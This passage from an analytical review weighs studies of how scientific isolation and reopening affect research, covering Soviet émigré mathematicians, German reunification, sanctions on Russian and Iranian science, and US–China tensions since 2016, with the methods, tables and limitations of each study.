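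Highly cited work declined as well. Among the quarter of Americans with the highest correlation, the yearly number of papers in the top 10% by citations fell by nearly a fifth after 1992, and the number in the top 5% fell by about 15%. The estimated fall for the top 1% was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Americans who wrote with an émigré escaped the decline, but they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

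Most of the harm fell on young mathematicians. Complete overlap with Soviet research raised a mathematician's chance of giving up publishing in any given year by about 50%, and the effect was far larger for those in the first ten years of their careers. Others moved to universities where researchers published much less.

Borjas and Doran then asked whether American mathematics as a whole had grown. They forecast each person's 1992–1999 output from that person's record up to 1991 and compared the forecast with the actual output.

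| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans most similar to the Soviets | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
| Quarter least similar | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
| All Americans already active | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 | +371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 | −236 |

The émigrés filled most of the gap left by the Americans, and the remaining shortfall is within the margin of error. The total was slightly above a second forecast, which ran to 2008, but again within the margin of error. The forecasts are rough. The one in the table was off by 39% for the least similar quarter of the Americans, whom the Soviet collapse should hardly have affected. Still, there is no sign of a boom under either forecast.

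### Fixed jobs and full journals

Western mathematics did not grow when the decades of separation from Soviet mathematics ended. Borjas and Doran think American mathematicians did gain ideas, but that a shortage of jobs, journal space and attention cancelled the benefit. They don't conclude from the lack of growth that Western mathematics had lost nothing during the separation.

The evidence for a shortage of jobs is good. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American mathematics departments that trained PhD students rose from 6,008 to 6,147, but it fell in the 82 leading departments. Immigrants from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs in 1991–92, and 12% of new American PhDs were unemployed in 1991. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help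 Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused.

Borjas and Doran also ran the regression separately for 26 countries. Among the ten with the most mathematicians, working on Soviet-style topics did more harm in countries where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians published in journals shared with other countries. In China, which received no émigrés, mathematicians who worked on Soviet-style topics if anything published a little more after 1992. Ten countries is a small sample, but this is the pattern one would expect if competition caused the harm.

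When a profession has a fixed number of jobs and journal pages, an influx of good ideas changes which papers are published much more than how many. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of what the Soviets contributed. Citations should be a better one. Total citations for mathematicians in America, including émigrés, were about 4% above forecast, but that difference is also within the margin of error.

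Counting papers has another problem, which Borjas and Doran do not discuss. Two isolated communities will sometimes prove the same theorem, just as the two space programmes each found the same radiation belt, and each proof counts as a paper. Once the border opens, the second proof is no longer publishable, so the count falls while knowledge stays the same. Some of the missing American papers may have been duplicates of this kind, but the count alone cannot show how many.

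Soviet mathematicians who emigrated published about 1.3 papers a year before 1992 and 1.6 afterwards, while the output of those who stayed fell from about 0.6 to 0.45. Neither change isolates the effect of contact. Borjas and Doran could identify émigrés only if they published after 1992, which inflates that group's average, and those who stayed lost much of their government funding just as they gained access to Western journals.

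The study predicts only that if a border shuts, some researchers at home who work on the same topics as the people now outside it will find it easier to get a job or have a paper accepted. This would help their careers, but the closure could still harm their field.

### Where the new ideas went

Other economists used the same event to study whether Western mathematicians absorbed Soviet work at all. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) ranks 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by how strong the Soviets had been in each, and compares the top three with the bottom three. It excludes every paper with a Soviet author, which removes émigrés who cite themselves.

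In a sample of 1,012 articles from leading journals around 1990, references to Soviet journals rose by 0.4 more per article in the Soviet-rich subfields than in the others. That is a large increase relative to the sample average, which was only 0.3 such references per article.

Agrawal and colleagues mainly studied team size. If the frontier of a field moves outwards, each researcher can master less of it, so researchers should specialise and collaborate more. In the Soviet-rich subfields, the average paper had 1.34 authors in the two decades before 1990 and 1.78 in the two decades after, while the average in the Soviet-poor subfields rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjusting for year and subfield, they put the extra growth in the Soviet-rich subfields at 8%. Researchers in those subfields also published on a narrower range of topics.

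Competition for jobs might also have pushed people into teams. Japan offers a way to check this because it took in almost no Soviet mathematicians. In Japanese journals, the extra growth in team size was about 7%. This is a clever check, though some of the papers in those journals will have come from other countries.

I would trust the citation result more than the one on teams.

In *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), Agrawal and colleagues found that the gap in team size took about eight years to become statistically significant and was still widening in 2010. This is consistent with a generation of mathematicians slowly learning new material, but also with any other slow trend that favoured those subfields. The main comparison rests on only six subfields, too few for the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty to be reliable. When the team instead ranked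 all 33 subfields on a sliding scale, the effect disappeared in the worldwide data, though not in the Japanese journals.

If Soviet ideas did reach Western mathematicians, some should have been better placed to use them than others. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They defined specialists as those who had published in only one of the 33 subfields before the Soviet collapse, and generalists as the 10% whose papers were spread most widely across subfields. They measured output as the number of papers plus the number of citations those papers later received.

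After the collapse, specialists in the areas where the Soviets had been strong produced about 16% more by this measure than specialists elsewhere, relative to their earlier records. Generalists in the same areas produced 37% less than generalists elsewhere. The pattern held among mathematicians in Japan. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that it takes deep knowledge of a subject to see quickly what a new theorem makes possible. Specialists also became more popular as co-authors, so generalists' losses may account for some of their gain.

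These gains can be reconciled with the losses that Borjas and Doran found. Teodoridis and colleagues included only people with at least four papers before the collapse, whereas many who dropped out of American mathematics were beginners. The average across all researchers can fall while established specialists do well. Teodoridis and colleagues studied only an opening, but their reasoning also implies that specialists would be the most likely to lose when a border closes.

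### East and West Germany

Germany offers a comparison that mathematics can't, because one scientific community was split in two and later reunited. The working paper *A natural experiment reveals the impact of geopolitical shocks* (Zhou, Akbaritabar and colleagues, 2026, Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research) traces research in both halves over 60 years using journal publications and regional economic data, with Austria and Switzerland as comparison countries.

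Research organisations in East and West Germany recovered from the Second World War in a similar way, even though the East rebuilt behind a closed border and with a weaker economy. This is some evidence against the view that isolation cripples a scientific community. But East German scientists were only partly isolated, because they still had colleagues in the rest of the Soviet bloc. A recovery in publications also doesn't show whether anyone abroad was using the work.

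East and West German science seem to have been unequal by 1990. In *Science after Communism*, Chan, Larivière and colleagues (2021) found that East German STEM researchers converged on their West German peers in productivity after reunification, as measured by publications, citations and journal quality. This convergence implies that the two groups differed in productivity at reunification.

It is unclear how much of that gap came from isolation, because reunification changed nearly everything about East German research at once. Bindler, Boelmann and colleagues (2026) report in *A Missed Opportunity?* that newcomers replaced nearly all the social science professors in the East. Zhou and colleagues found that reunification, which put West Germans in control, changed what eastern institutions worked on, and that a country's research can be reshaped within about a decade. Where the professors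 were replaced, a shift in topics is weak evidence of how renewed contact affects scientists who stay.

Contact also resumed unevenly. *Meet me in the middle* (2017), a study of Germany's research network after reunification, compared ten fields in which East and West had been about equally strong with ten that one side had dominated. Collaboration between East and West grew more in the balanced fields. The researchers think this happened because scholars in the most productive regions prefer to work with people from other top regions. They had no regional data on income or population from before reunification, so they could not rule out that the two sets of fields differed in other ways. If they are right, scientists who fell furthest behind during a separation are the last to find partners when it ends.

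## Sanctions and boycotts against Russia and Iran

Modern sanctions isolate scientists differently from the mail breakdown of 1917 or Soviet censorship. Russian and Iranian researchers can still find much of the foreign literature online, but it has become harder for them to work with foreigners, travel to conferences, pay journal fees or get papers accepted. Two studies, both about Russia, estimate causal effects. The rest of the evidence, including everything on Iran, consists of counts and interviews, which can't separate the effects of sanctions from those of war, repression or shrinking budgets.

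### The sanctions of 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the European Union imposed travel bans, asset freezes and limits on trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. None of these measures banned joint research. Makkonen and Mitze (2023), in *Geopolitical conflicts, sanctions and international knowledge flows*, examined whether it declined anyway. They used a gravity model, a tool from trade economics that predicts more exchange between countries that are large and close together. They measured joint papers as a percentage of the two countries' average output for every pair among 35 countries from 1995 to 2018, then compared EU–Russia pairs with other pairs before and after 2014.

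The estimated fall in Russia's collaboration depends heavily on the comparison group. An earlier version, Makkonen and Mitze's *Geo-political conflicts, economic sanctions and international knowledge flows* (2021), puts the fall at 56–70% when the comparison includes pairs within the EU. This exaggerates Russia's loss, because European integration was already raising collaboration inside the EU. Without those pairs the fall is about 15%, and the statistical evidence for it is borderline, since the 95% range just reaches zero.

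In the published article, Makkonen and Mitze call 15% a lower bound, but it could still be too high. The remaining comparison group includes pairs such as Russia and China. If Russians who lost European partners turned to Chinese ones, the sanctions raised collaboration in the comparison group. Makkonen and Mitze left out Brazil, India, China and South Africa one at a time and still found a significant fall, so the result does not depend on any one of them.

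The timing fits a causal effect better in some fields than in others. In technology, the physical sciences and dual-use subjects, the gap opened in 2014 and then widened. In the life sciences, collaboration with Russia had already been losing ground since the late 2000s, and in the social sciences and humanities the effect was not significant. Makkonen and Mitze attribute the damage to reduced travel, suspended dual-use projects and lost EU funding. But the EU's new research programme, Horizon 2020, also began in 2014 and no longer funded Russian partners automatically, so some of the 15% may come from a change in funding rules that had nothing to do with Crimea.

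### Russian economists after February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought much harsher measures. Most European governments and the European Commission stopped official projects with Russian institutions but left individual scientists free to collaborate. *The academic cost of international conflict* (Sánchez Bachiller, 2025) measured what happened to economists based in Russia.

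He chose economics because its researchers need no expensive equipment, write in small teams and work on topics that interest people everywhere. A lack of equipment therefore can't explain a fall in their output, and it is fairly clear which papers are Russian.

He used English-language papers published from 2002 to 2021 in the better half of economics journals, so the war could not have changed their content. He compared 1,320 papers that had at least one author in Russia with 16,799 other papers from the same journal issues, since papers in one issue reach the same readers and are of roughly similar quality. The regression has a constant for each paper and for each year, and it adjusts for a paper's age because citations rise and fall as papers get older.

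After the invasion, the Russian papers received about 6% fewer citations than they otherwise would have, with a 95% range from under 1% to about 11%. The loss was about 11% for papers with at least half their authors in Russia. Citations were down about 10% in 2022 and 13% in 2023, but had recovered by 2024. Papers in the top 10% of journals had no significant loss, but that group is small, and a 9% loss would also fit the data.

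Citations from Russia fell by about 41%, while those from outside Russia fell by a statistically insignificant 2% and those from North America hardly changed. The data therefore don't support a foreign boycott as the explanation. The pattern is almost the reverse of that in the First World War, when scientists stopped citing enemy research and turned to research from their own countries.

Sánchez Bachiller thinks that Russian economists lost access to international journals. They cite one another a lot, so when their new papers did not appear, their older papers lost citations too, which made those papers less visible to everyone. On this account, a community that mostly cites itself is more vulnerable to isolation.

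To test this, he matched 1,266 economists in Russia with 2,487 abroad who had careers of the same length and similar records. Those in Russia published 9.4% fewer journal papers after the invasion. Their output fell by about 11% in English but did not change significantly in other languages. Working papers and books did not fall significantly either, so he concludes that the economists were about as productive as before but had trouble getting published.

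The evidence for steady productivity is weaker than it sounds. The estimated fall in working papers and books was also about 10%, but with a much wider margin of error. Total output fell by a statistically significant 14%. Journal papers made up a larger share of the Russians' work after the invasion. If journals had been rejecting manuscripts that then remained working papers, that share should have shrunk.

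The drop in Russian economists' output doesn't by itself explain the 41% fall. If they publish 10% fewer papers, their citations to everyone should fall by about 10%, including those to the comparison papers, and the regression removes any such common fall. So either the papers that disappeared were mostly the ones that cited other Russians, or Russians who still published cited their compatriots less. Sánchez Bachiller considered whether Russians had dropped such references to signal that they opposed the war, but thought it unlikely because citations from economists who emigrated fell no more than citations from those who stayed. Journals might also have kept accepting Russian papers that engaged with the international literature while more local ones dropped out, and his data can't rule this out.

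Emigration seems to have helped, after a delay. Economists who left Russia produced about 55% more works than similar colleagues who stayed, and perhaps 25% more journal papers. The gain in papers was clearest for those who left in 2022, while later emigrants showed no significant gain by the end of the data. Sánchez Bachiller warns that these results may be only descriptive, since people with good foreign contacts find it easier to leave and to publish. *Четверть ученых попавшего под санкции МФТИ уехала за границу* (2026), a Russian-language BlackSeaNews report, reports that at least 129 of 577 researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology had emigrated, and that they had better scientific results than those who stayed. The same caution applies to that comparison.

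Studying economics makes the estimates cleaner but limits how far they apply. They cover the loss of journal access, travel and goodwill, but not of instruments or software. The Moscow institute is under direct US sanctions, and one of its physicists told the news service Science|Business that the institute could not buy US-linked hardware or software and that even his private account on the code-sharing site GitHub had been suspended (Science|Business' *China becomes Russia’s biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties*). Sciences that depend on such hardware and software probably lost more than economics did. A field whose Russian researchers cite one another less than Russian economists do would probably have lost fewer citations.

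### Did Russian collaboration collapse or move east?

There is a separate dispute, based on descriptive counts, over whether Russia's collaboration with the rest of the world collapsed after 2022. Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war* (2024) reported a collapse, using figures from the data company Clarivate. In their reply, *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues argued that Russian science had shrunk but remained about as international as before.

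| Measure | Earlier | Later | Cited as evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian papers with a US co-author | 10.1% (2021) | 6.7% (2023) | collapse |
| Russian papers with a German co-author | 10% (2021) | 5.4% (2023) | collapse |
| Russian papers with a Chinese co-author | 7.1% (2021) | 7.4% (2023) | China becoming Russia's main partner |
| All Russian journal papers in January | 6,265 (2022) | 3,282 (2024) | a shrinking science system |
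| Russian papers with any foreign co-author | 37–47% (2022) | about 40% (2024) | stable collaboration |

The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest. Zhang and colleagues accept that the number of papers with foreign co-authors roughly halved between 2022 and 2024. Clarivate's analysts put the domestic share of Russian output at two-thirds, so about 33% had foreign co-authors, not far below the 40% in the reply.

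Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science* (2024), Zhang and colleagues measured relative intensity, which for Russia and Germany is:

(Germany's share of Russia's collaborations) ÷ (Germany's share of all collaborations that don't involve Russia)

A value of 1 means that Russians work with Germans as much as Germany's weight in world science would predict. The measure would barely change if Russia lost half of its joint papers with every country at once, so it is good for detecting whether Russians have switched partners but poor for detecting whether they have become isolated. By this measure, Russian collaboration was stable with the United States, slightly weaker with Germany and stronger with China and India.

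That last result doesn't mean that the work moved east. Russia and China published 3,538 joint papers in 2022 and 3,280 in 2023, though Science|Business expected the 2023 figure to rise by a few hundred as late records came in. Collaboration with India stalled. China overtook Germany and the United States as Russia's largest partner mainly because collaboration with those two countries fell. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026), which covers a longer period, found that Russia's ties with the West were dissolving while those with neighbouring countries grew, and that Russian scholars had become less prominent in most countries' joint work.

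Data from the EU side suggest more stability. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) found that the rate of collaboration between Russia and nine of the EU's older members was largely stable from 2021 to 2024, particularly for papers by two countries alone. The main decline, from 16.9% to 14.8%, was in physics and astronomy papers involving several countries. The estimates have wide margins of error, and some of the 2024 papers will have come from projects that began before the invasion.

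Particle physics was the clearest exception to the stability that Zhang and colleagues reported. Before 2022, Russia ranked between fifth and seventh among countries publishing with CERN. In 2023 it ranked 16th, although CERN's agreements with Russian institutes had not yet expired. Collaboration with NASA in astronomy continued to grow, and work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on frozen soils seemed unaffected. Zhang and colleagues suggest that partners kept working with Russians where they were hard to replace, as on the International Space Station, and stopped where Russia mostly used equipment run by others.

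The four researchers blame the fall in Russian output mainly on internal causes such as repression and emigration. Their best evidence is that the number of Russian papers in 30 Russian journals also fell, by 25% between 2022 and 2023, which foreign editors can't have caused. One of the four used to work for Russia's science ministry, as they disclose, but the figures from Clarivate don't contradict them on this point. Their explanation also fits what is known about journal policies. Only one journal, the *Journal of Molecular Structure*, appears to have openly banned authors with Russian affiliations, although some scientists say that others did so quietly.

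The fall in Russian conference papers shows how hard it is to separate these causes. *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (Science|Business, 2023) reports that conference papers with a Russian author fell from about 35,000 in 2021 to 20,000 in 2022. Direct flights had stopped, visas were hard to get and Russian bank cards no longer worked in Europe. But Russia's science ministry had also stopped counting conferences when it assessed scientists. Universities had earlier used conference papers to raise their publication totals, so some of the lost papers may have mattered little.

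Scientists disagree about how much fear contributed. Russian courts have tried several physicists for treason, and an American cancer researcher told Science|Business that some former colleagues were afraid to take his calls. A scientist still in Russia thought fear was not an important factor and blamed travel costs and visas.

Scientific exchange can also continue after official ties are cut, either directly or through third countries. The Czech Technical University in Prague suspended cooperation with Russian institutions in March 2022, but its physicists later signed papers with authors from Russian institutes whose assets the EU had frozen, according to Hrubeš (2026), in *Pod články vědců ČVUT jsou podepsaní i Rusové z ústavů*. Andrey Kalinichev, a Russian-born scientist in France, told Times Higher Education that he expected Western know-how to keep reaching Russia second-hand through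 Chinese colleagues.

### Iran's growing but less visible science

Iran's scientific output grew rapidly during decades of US sanctions. Kokabisaghi, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of United States political sanctions on international collaborations and research*, counted 14,518 Iranian papers in 1988–2002 and 443,041 in 2003–2017, a thirtyfold rise, while world output roughly doubled. Iran's rate of international collaboration also rose between 2010 and 2015, when sanctions were tight.

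These numbers don't show that sanctions were harmless, because Iran's rank by number of papers improved much more than its rank by citations and other measures of visibility. Kokabisaghi and colleagues offer several reasons for this gap. International databases had begun to include many more Iranian journals, and universities tied promotion to publication counts. Some publishers refused Iranian manuscripts for fear of breaking US rules, which pushed authors towards newer and less visible journals. *Illogical and Unethical Scientific Sanctions Against Iranian Authors* (Zarghami, 2013) describes one such refusal, in which an American psychiatry journal told the authors that it could not consider their paper because the Iranian government supported their institution.

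Comparing Iran with similar countries is more informative than looking at Iran's trend alone. *Evolution of Iran’s health research system over the past 50 years*, a literature review, reports that Iran's international collaboration grew about as fast as Egypt's and Israel's between 2005 and 2014, and faster than Turkey's. This suggests that sanctions had little effect on the number of joint papers, though Iran was expanding its universities quickly and might have outpaced all three countries without sanctions.

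Interviews can show harms that publication counts miss. For *How the US Sanctions Are Affecting the Health Research System in Iran?* (2021), Dehghani, Mesgarpour and colleagues interviewed 24 health researchers at one university in Tabriz after the United States reimposed severe sanctions in 2018. One said that the price of a chemical had tripled within a year. Others had bought counterfeit materials or waited months when a device broke. Foreign websites, databases and online courses blocked Iranian internet addresses, and open-access journals could not take payment from Iranian banks. A nuclear medicine researcher changed fields because the materials were unavailable.

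Everyone in that study worked under sanctions, so it has no comparison group. Its participants came from one of Iran's largest medical universities, and Dehghani and colleagues think smaller universities may have fared worse. The interviews also show that internet access doesn't guarantee access to research, since foreign providers can refuse readers because of the country they connect from.

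## US–China tensions since 2016

Russia and Iran faced formal sanctions, but most scientific contact between the United States and China has stayed lawful. The pressure on it has come from political rhetoric, investigations and suspicion. These tensions therefore offer the best available evidence on chilling effects, where scientists avoid contact that is still legal. However, the tensions built up gradually, so it is hard to date the start of the disruption.

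### Rhetoric, investigations and prosecutions

By the 2010s the United States and China were each other's largest research partners. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, date the deterioration in relations from 2016.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Donald Trump's presidential campaign presents China as an economic and strategic threat |
| 2018 | The State Department shortens visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields, and the trade war begins |
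| August 2018 | The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government funder of medical research, asks universities to investigate undisclosed foreign funding |
| November 2018 | The Justice Department launches the China Initiative against economic espionage |
| Early 2022 | The Justice Department ends the China Initiative |

The investigations directly affected few people. By July 2021, the disclosed NIH cases covered 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of them involved funding or activities in China (Jia, Roberts et al., *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, 2024). Some scientists lost grants or jobs. The China Initiative produced 77 cases. Only a small share included charges of economic espionage (Aghion, Antonin et al., *Scientific Isolation?*, 2025). Many concerned researchers who had not told US funders about Chinese affiliations or income.

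In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that there was "scant evidence" that the results had justified the cost. The NIH investigations lasted six years. Monica Bertagnolli, a later NIH director, then acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on politics in health research.

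Because these pressures overlapped, none of the studies can cleanly separate the effect of one from the effect of another.

### Students and researchers of Chinese descent

Flynn and colleagues first studied students, using CVs from ORCID, an online register where academics can post their careers. They inferred each person's ethnicity from their name. Among 129,223 people who started doctorates in science and technology between 2008 and 2019, they compared ethnically Chinese students with everyone else. Their regression controlled for field, year and the country of each student's previous degree.

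From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol in a US programme, relative to other students. This is a fall of about 15%, since 24% of the whole sample enrolled in the United States. Among students from the top tenth of universities, the fall was 5.7 points. Most of the students who would otherwise have enrolled in the United States seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries, since enrolment in China did not rise. The share of ethnically Chinese graduates of US universities who took their first job in the United States also fell by 3.6 points, or about 4%.

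ORCID users publish more than other academics, so the figures may not hold for all students. Flynn and colleagues roughly estimate that 5,760 Chinese nationals who would have started US doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not.

They then compared 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States with 228,139 researchers of other ethnicities who had similar records. After 2016 the ethnically Chinese group published about 8% fewer papers, and about 11% fewer in US journals, than they otherwise would have. Its members were also 10% more likely to stop publishing. Some of this loss may have come from the shortage of Chinese doctoral students, since professors of Chinese descent are more likely to depend on them.

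The team also examined whether scientists in China still used American research. In 2.1 million papers by teams based there, it compared the share of references to US papers with the share to British papers, almost the same method that Iaria and colleagues used for the First World War. After 2016, the US share fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or about 6.5% of the references that Chinese authors gave to US work. The fall was 3.2 points for recent papers in the top 1% by citations.

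One weakness of this comparison is that Chinese authors gave about 22% of their references to US papers and under 4% to British ones, so the same proportional fall in both would take more points off the US share. If Chinese authors had found more to cite at home, and each share had shrunk by just under 8% of its size, the US share would have lost about 1.4 points more than the British one, which is the entire estimate. The best answer to this objection is that the two shares moved in parallel before 2016, when Chinese science was already growing quickly.

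American authors cited Chinese papers no less than British authors did. Reading less US work also seems to have done Chinese scientists little harm by 2019, when the data end. Flynn and colleagues compared 5,983 scientists in China who had cited unusually many US papers with 5,994 who had cited unusually many British ones. The first group's output fell by a statistically insignificant 2%, and did not change when papers were weighted by the standing of their journals. Three or four years may have been too short for a loss to appear, and the estimates were falling slightly.

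### American scientists with Chinese co-authors

Jia and colleagues defined exposure by collaboration instead of ethnicity. They studied senior life scientists in the United States, since the NIH funds that field. The affected group was 35,140 scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had published with people in other foreign countries but not with anyone in China up to 2018.

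From 2019 to 2021 the affected scientists published about 2% fewer life-science papers than they otherwise would have, and those papers drew about 10% fewer citations. The scientists did not replace their lost Chinese collaborators with partners from other countries.

Scientists with Chinese co-authors had initially published 5.9 papers a year, compared with 3.0 for the others. Jia and colleagues therefore let the trend vary with each scientist's earlier productivity and with whether they were Asian, and also reweighted the comparison group to resemble the affected one. Either adjustment roughly halved the estimated fall in citations, to the 10% given above, so the size of that figure depends heavily on adjusting for the right differences. The citation gap between the groups opened only in 2019.

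The pandemic is a more serious problem, because scientists with partners in China may have suffered more from Chinese lockdowns than those with partners in Europe. But the decline began a year before Covid and was larger in fields that relied more on the NIH or on Chinese partners, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may have added to it. The study also can't show whether the work got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite it.

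Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, and most said the tensions had harmed their research. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the laboratory. Others had never been investigated but feared that any reporting mistake would draw scrutiny, so they felt they had to choose between US grants and Chinese partners. Several had depended on laboratories or machines in China, and some had changed research direction.

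Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, measured how common such changes were across science and technology. They matched 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were in other countries. To detect a change of topic, they compared the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those cited in his or her earlier ones.

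From 2019, the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5% less US federal funding a year than the comparison group and moved further from their old topics. Those who changed topic lost less money, and their federal funding was not significantly different from that of scientists in the comparison group who had also changed topic. Changing topic may not be the reason they lost less, because scientists who can move easily may also be better at winning grants.

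Changing topic reduced the funding loss for some scientists, but not for those who were Asian, junior or in the most sensitive fields. By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. People of Asian descent made up 56% of the scientists with Chinese partners but 64% of those in that group who stopped publishing.

The data don't show whether these scientists applied for fewer grants or won a smaller share of those they applied for. Li and colleagues also found that changing topic was associated with fewer citations, so the pivot penalty may account for some of the 10% loss in Jia and colleagues' data.

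### Chinese scientists with American co-authors

Aghion and colleagues studied the Chinese side of the same partnerships. They used the publication database Scopus to identify 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on US co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones. They compared this group with 17,858 researchers in China who had relied on European co-authors and had no American ones, and followed both groups from 2013 to 2021.

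After 2018 the first group found fewer new American co-authors and worked with people from elsewhere instead. These new collaborators had weaker publication and citation records on average. The group published only about 1% fewer papers, a drop barely distinguishable from zero, but its papers in the top 5% of journals fell by about 9% and its citations by about 6%. Citations from other Chinese authors fell too, so American hostility can't be the whole explanation.

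The loss was larger than the American share of the work. If one of a paper's four authors is American, losing that author might be expected to reduce output by a quarter of a paper. Aghion and colleagues found that the number of top-journal papers fell about four times as much as this would predict, as if each paper had depended on its American author.

The best-cited third of the Chinese researchers lost almost five times as many citations a year as the middle third, though they had started with only about two and a half times as many. Losses were also larger for Chinese scientists whose American co-authors had usually been listed last, the project leader's position in most laboratory sciences. These scientists published about 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those whose American co-authors had played supporting roles had almost no decline.

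The direction of the average effect is more certain than its size. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024), put the fall in citations at 13%, more than twice the current estimate. The groups also followed parallel trends before 2018 only after adjustment for differences in field, seniority and past output. Without those adjustments, the check for parallel trends often failed, although the average fall was similar.

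### When the damage began and what caused it

The studies disagree about when the damage began. Flynn and colleagues date it to 2016, two years before the main policies, and conclude that fear and perceived hostility caused most of it. Aghion and colleagues date it to 2018, and Jia and colleagues find no sign of it until 2019.

An effect in 2016 seems too early for Flynn and colleagues' explanation. Students who started a US doctorate that autumn had mostly applied around the end of 2015, before the first primary vote, and many papers published in 2016 were also written in 2015. Something other than the campaign may have started the decline. The fall in enrolment kept growing, however, and reached five points by 2018, so the later part is easier to attribute to politics.

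The other evidence for fear is stronger. Enrolment also fell among ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China. Ethnically Chinese researchers with no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses lost about as much output as those with such ties. Enrolment fell mainly in Republican-leaning states and not at all in Democratic-leaning ones, whereas a federal visa rule would have affected both. The rate at which officials refused student visas to Chinese applicants also did not jump in 2016.

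Flynn and colleagues also obtained application records from two universities. Relative applications from Chinese nationals fell by about a third at the university in a Republican-leaning state and did not fall at the other. These records are useful because people decide whether to apply before any official makes a decision about them, but two universities is a very small sample.

One result in the study of life scientists doesn't fit the idea that fear reduced the work of everyone of Chinese descent. Among scientists with no Chinese co-authors, citations of Asian researchers rose by about 9% after 2018 relative to those of non-Asian researchers. This rise and the 8% loss can both be true, because "Asian" includes people of Indian, Japanese and Korean descent, and because the years 2016 to 2018 count as "before" in one study and "after" in the other. But the rise is a reason to doubt that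 the 8% loss applies to established scientists in every field.

The NIH investigations probably did most of their damage through fear among scientists who were never investigated, so fear and policy are not entirely separate causes. The NIH had investigated 214 scientists in the disclosed cases, while the affected group in Jia and colleagues' study alone had 35,140 members. Even if all 214 had belonged to that group and stopped publishing, they would account for less than half of the estimated 10% fall in citations. Universities where the press had reported investigations also did no worse than others.

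In 2021, 51% of Chinese scientists in the United States reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists. Flynn and colleagues also cite a survey in which 61% of US scientists of Chinese descent had considered leaving the country. Some scientists also seem to have changed what they cite. After 2016, US teams with an ethnically Chinese member cited Chinese work less, even though US teams in general did not.

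Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found a similar adjustment in computer science. After 2018, security-related words became rarer in the titles and abstracts of papers with Chinese affiliations but more common in the field worldwide. She describes these data as preliminary, and they would look the same whether researchers had changed their topics or only their wording.

A chill can also come from people who are not themselves afraid. In a 2026 experiment by Furnas, Jia, Roberts and Wang, summarised in Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, 7,154 US scientists read a grant proposal that had already passed peer review. The proposal was the same for everyone, except that the foreign partner was in Germany for some and in China for others.

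| Response | German partner | Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|
| US scientists: fund without conditions | 48% | 30% |
| US scientists: reject | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Policymakers and foreign policy experts: fund without conditions | 68% | 28% |
| Policymakers and foreign policy experts: reject | 2.3% | 12.6% |

The gap persisted among Asian American scientists and among those who had worked with Chinese colleagues. Because the partner's country was randomly assigned, only the country can explain the gap, so this is the clearest causal evidence in the US–China research. But the grant was hypothetical, and most scientists who hesitated wanted safeguards, such as a ban on military affiliation, rather than a refusal. The gap may help explain the drop in federal funding that Li and colleagues found, since scientists like these review real proposals.

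### Which country lost more

The estimates differ partly because each team measured a different kind of contact.

| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Papers | Quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Similar researchers of other ethnicities | −8% | −9%, papers weighted by journal impact |
| Flynn and colleagues | Scientists in China who cited much US work | Scientists in China who cited much British work | −2% (not significant) | no change, papers weighted by journal impact |
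| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with co-authors in China | US life scientists with other foreign co-authors | −2% | −10%, citations |
| Aghion and colleagues | Scientists in China with US co-authors | Scientists in China with European co-authors | −1% | −6%, citations |

The first two rows show a loss for the United States but not for China. Aghion and colleagues, in the last row, also found almost no loss in the number of Chinese papers. They did find a loss in quality, among people who had lost colleagues rather than people who had merely read fewer American papers. Their data run two years longer as well.

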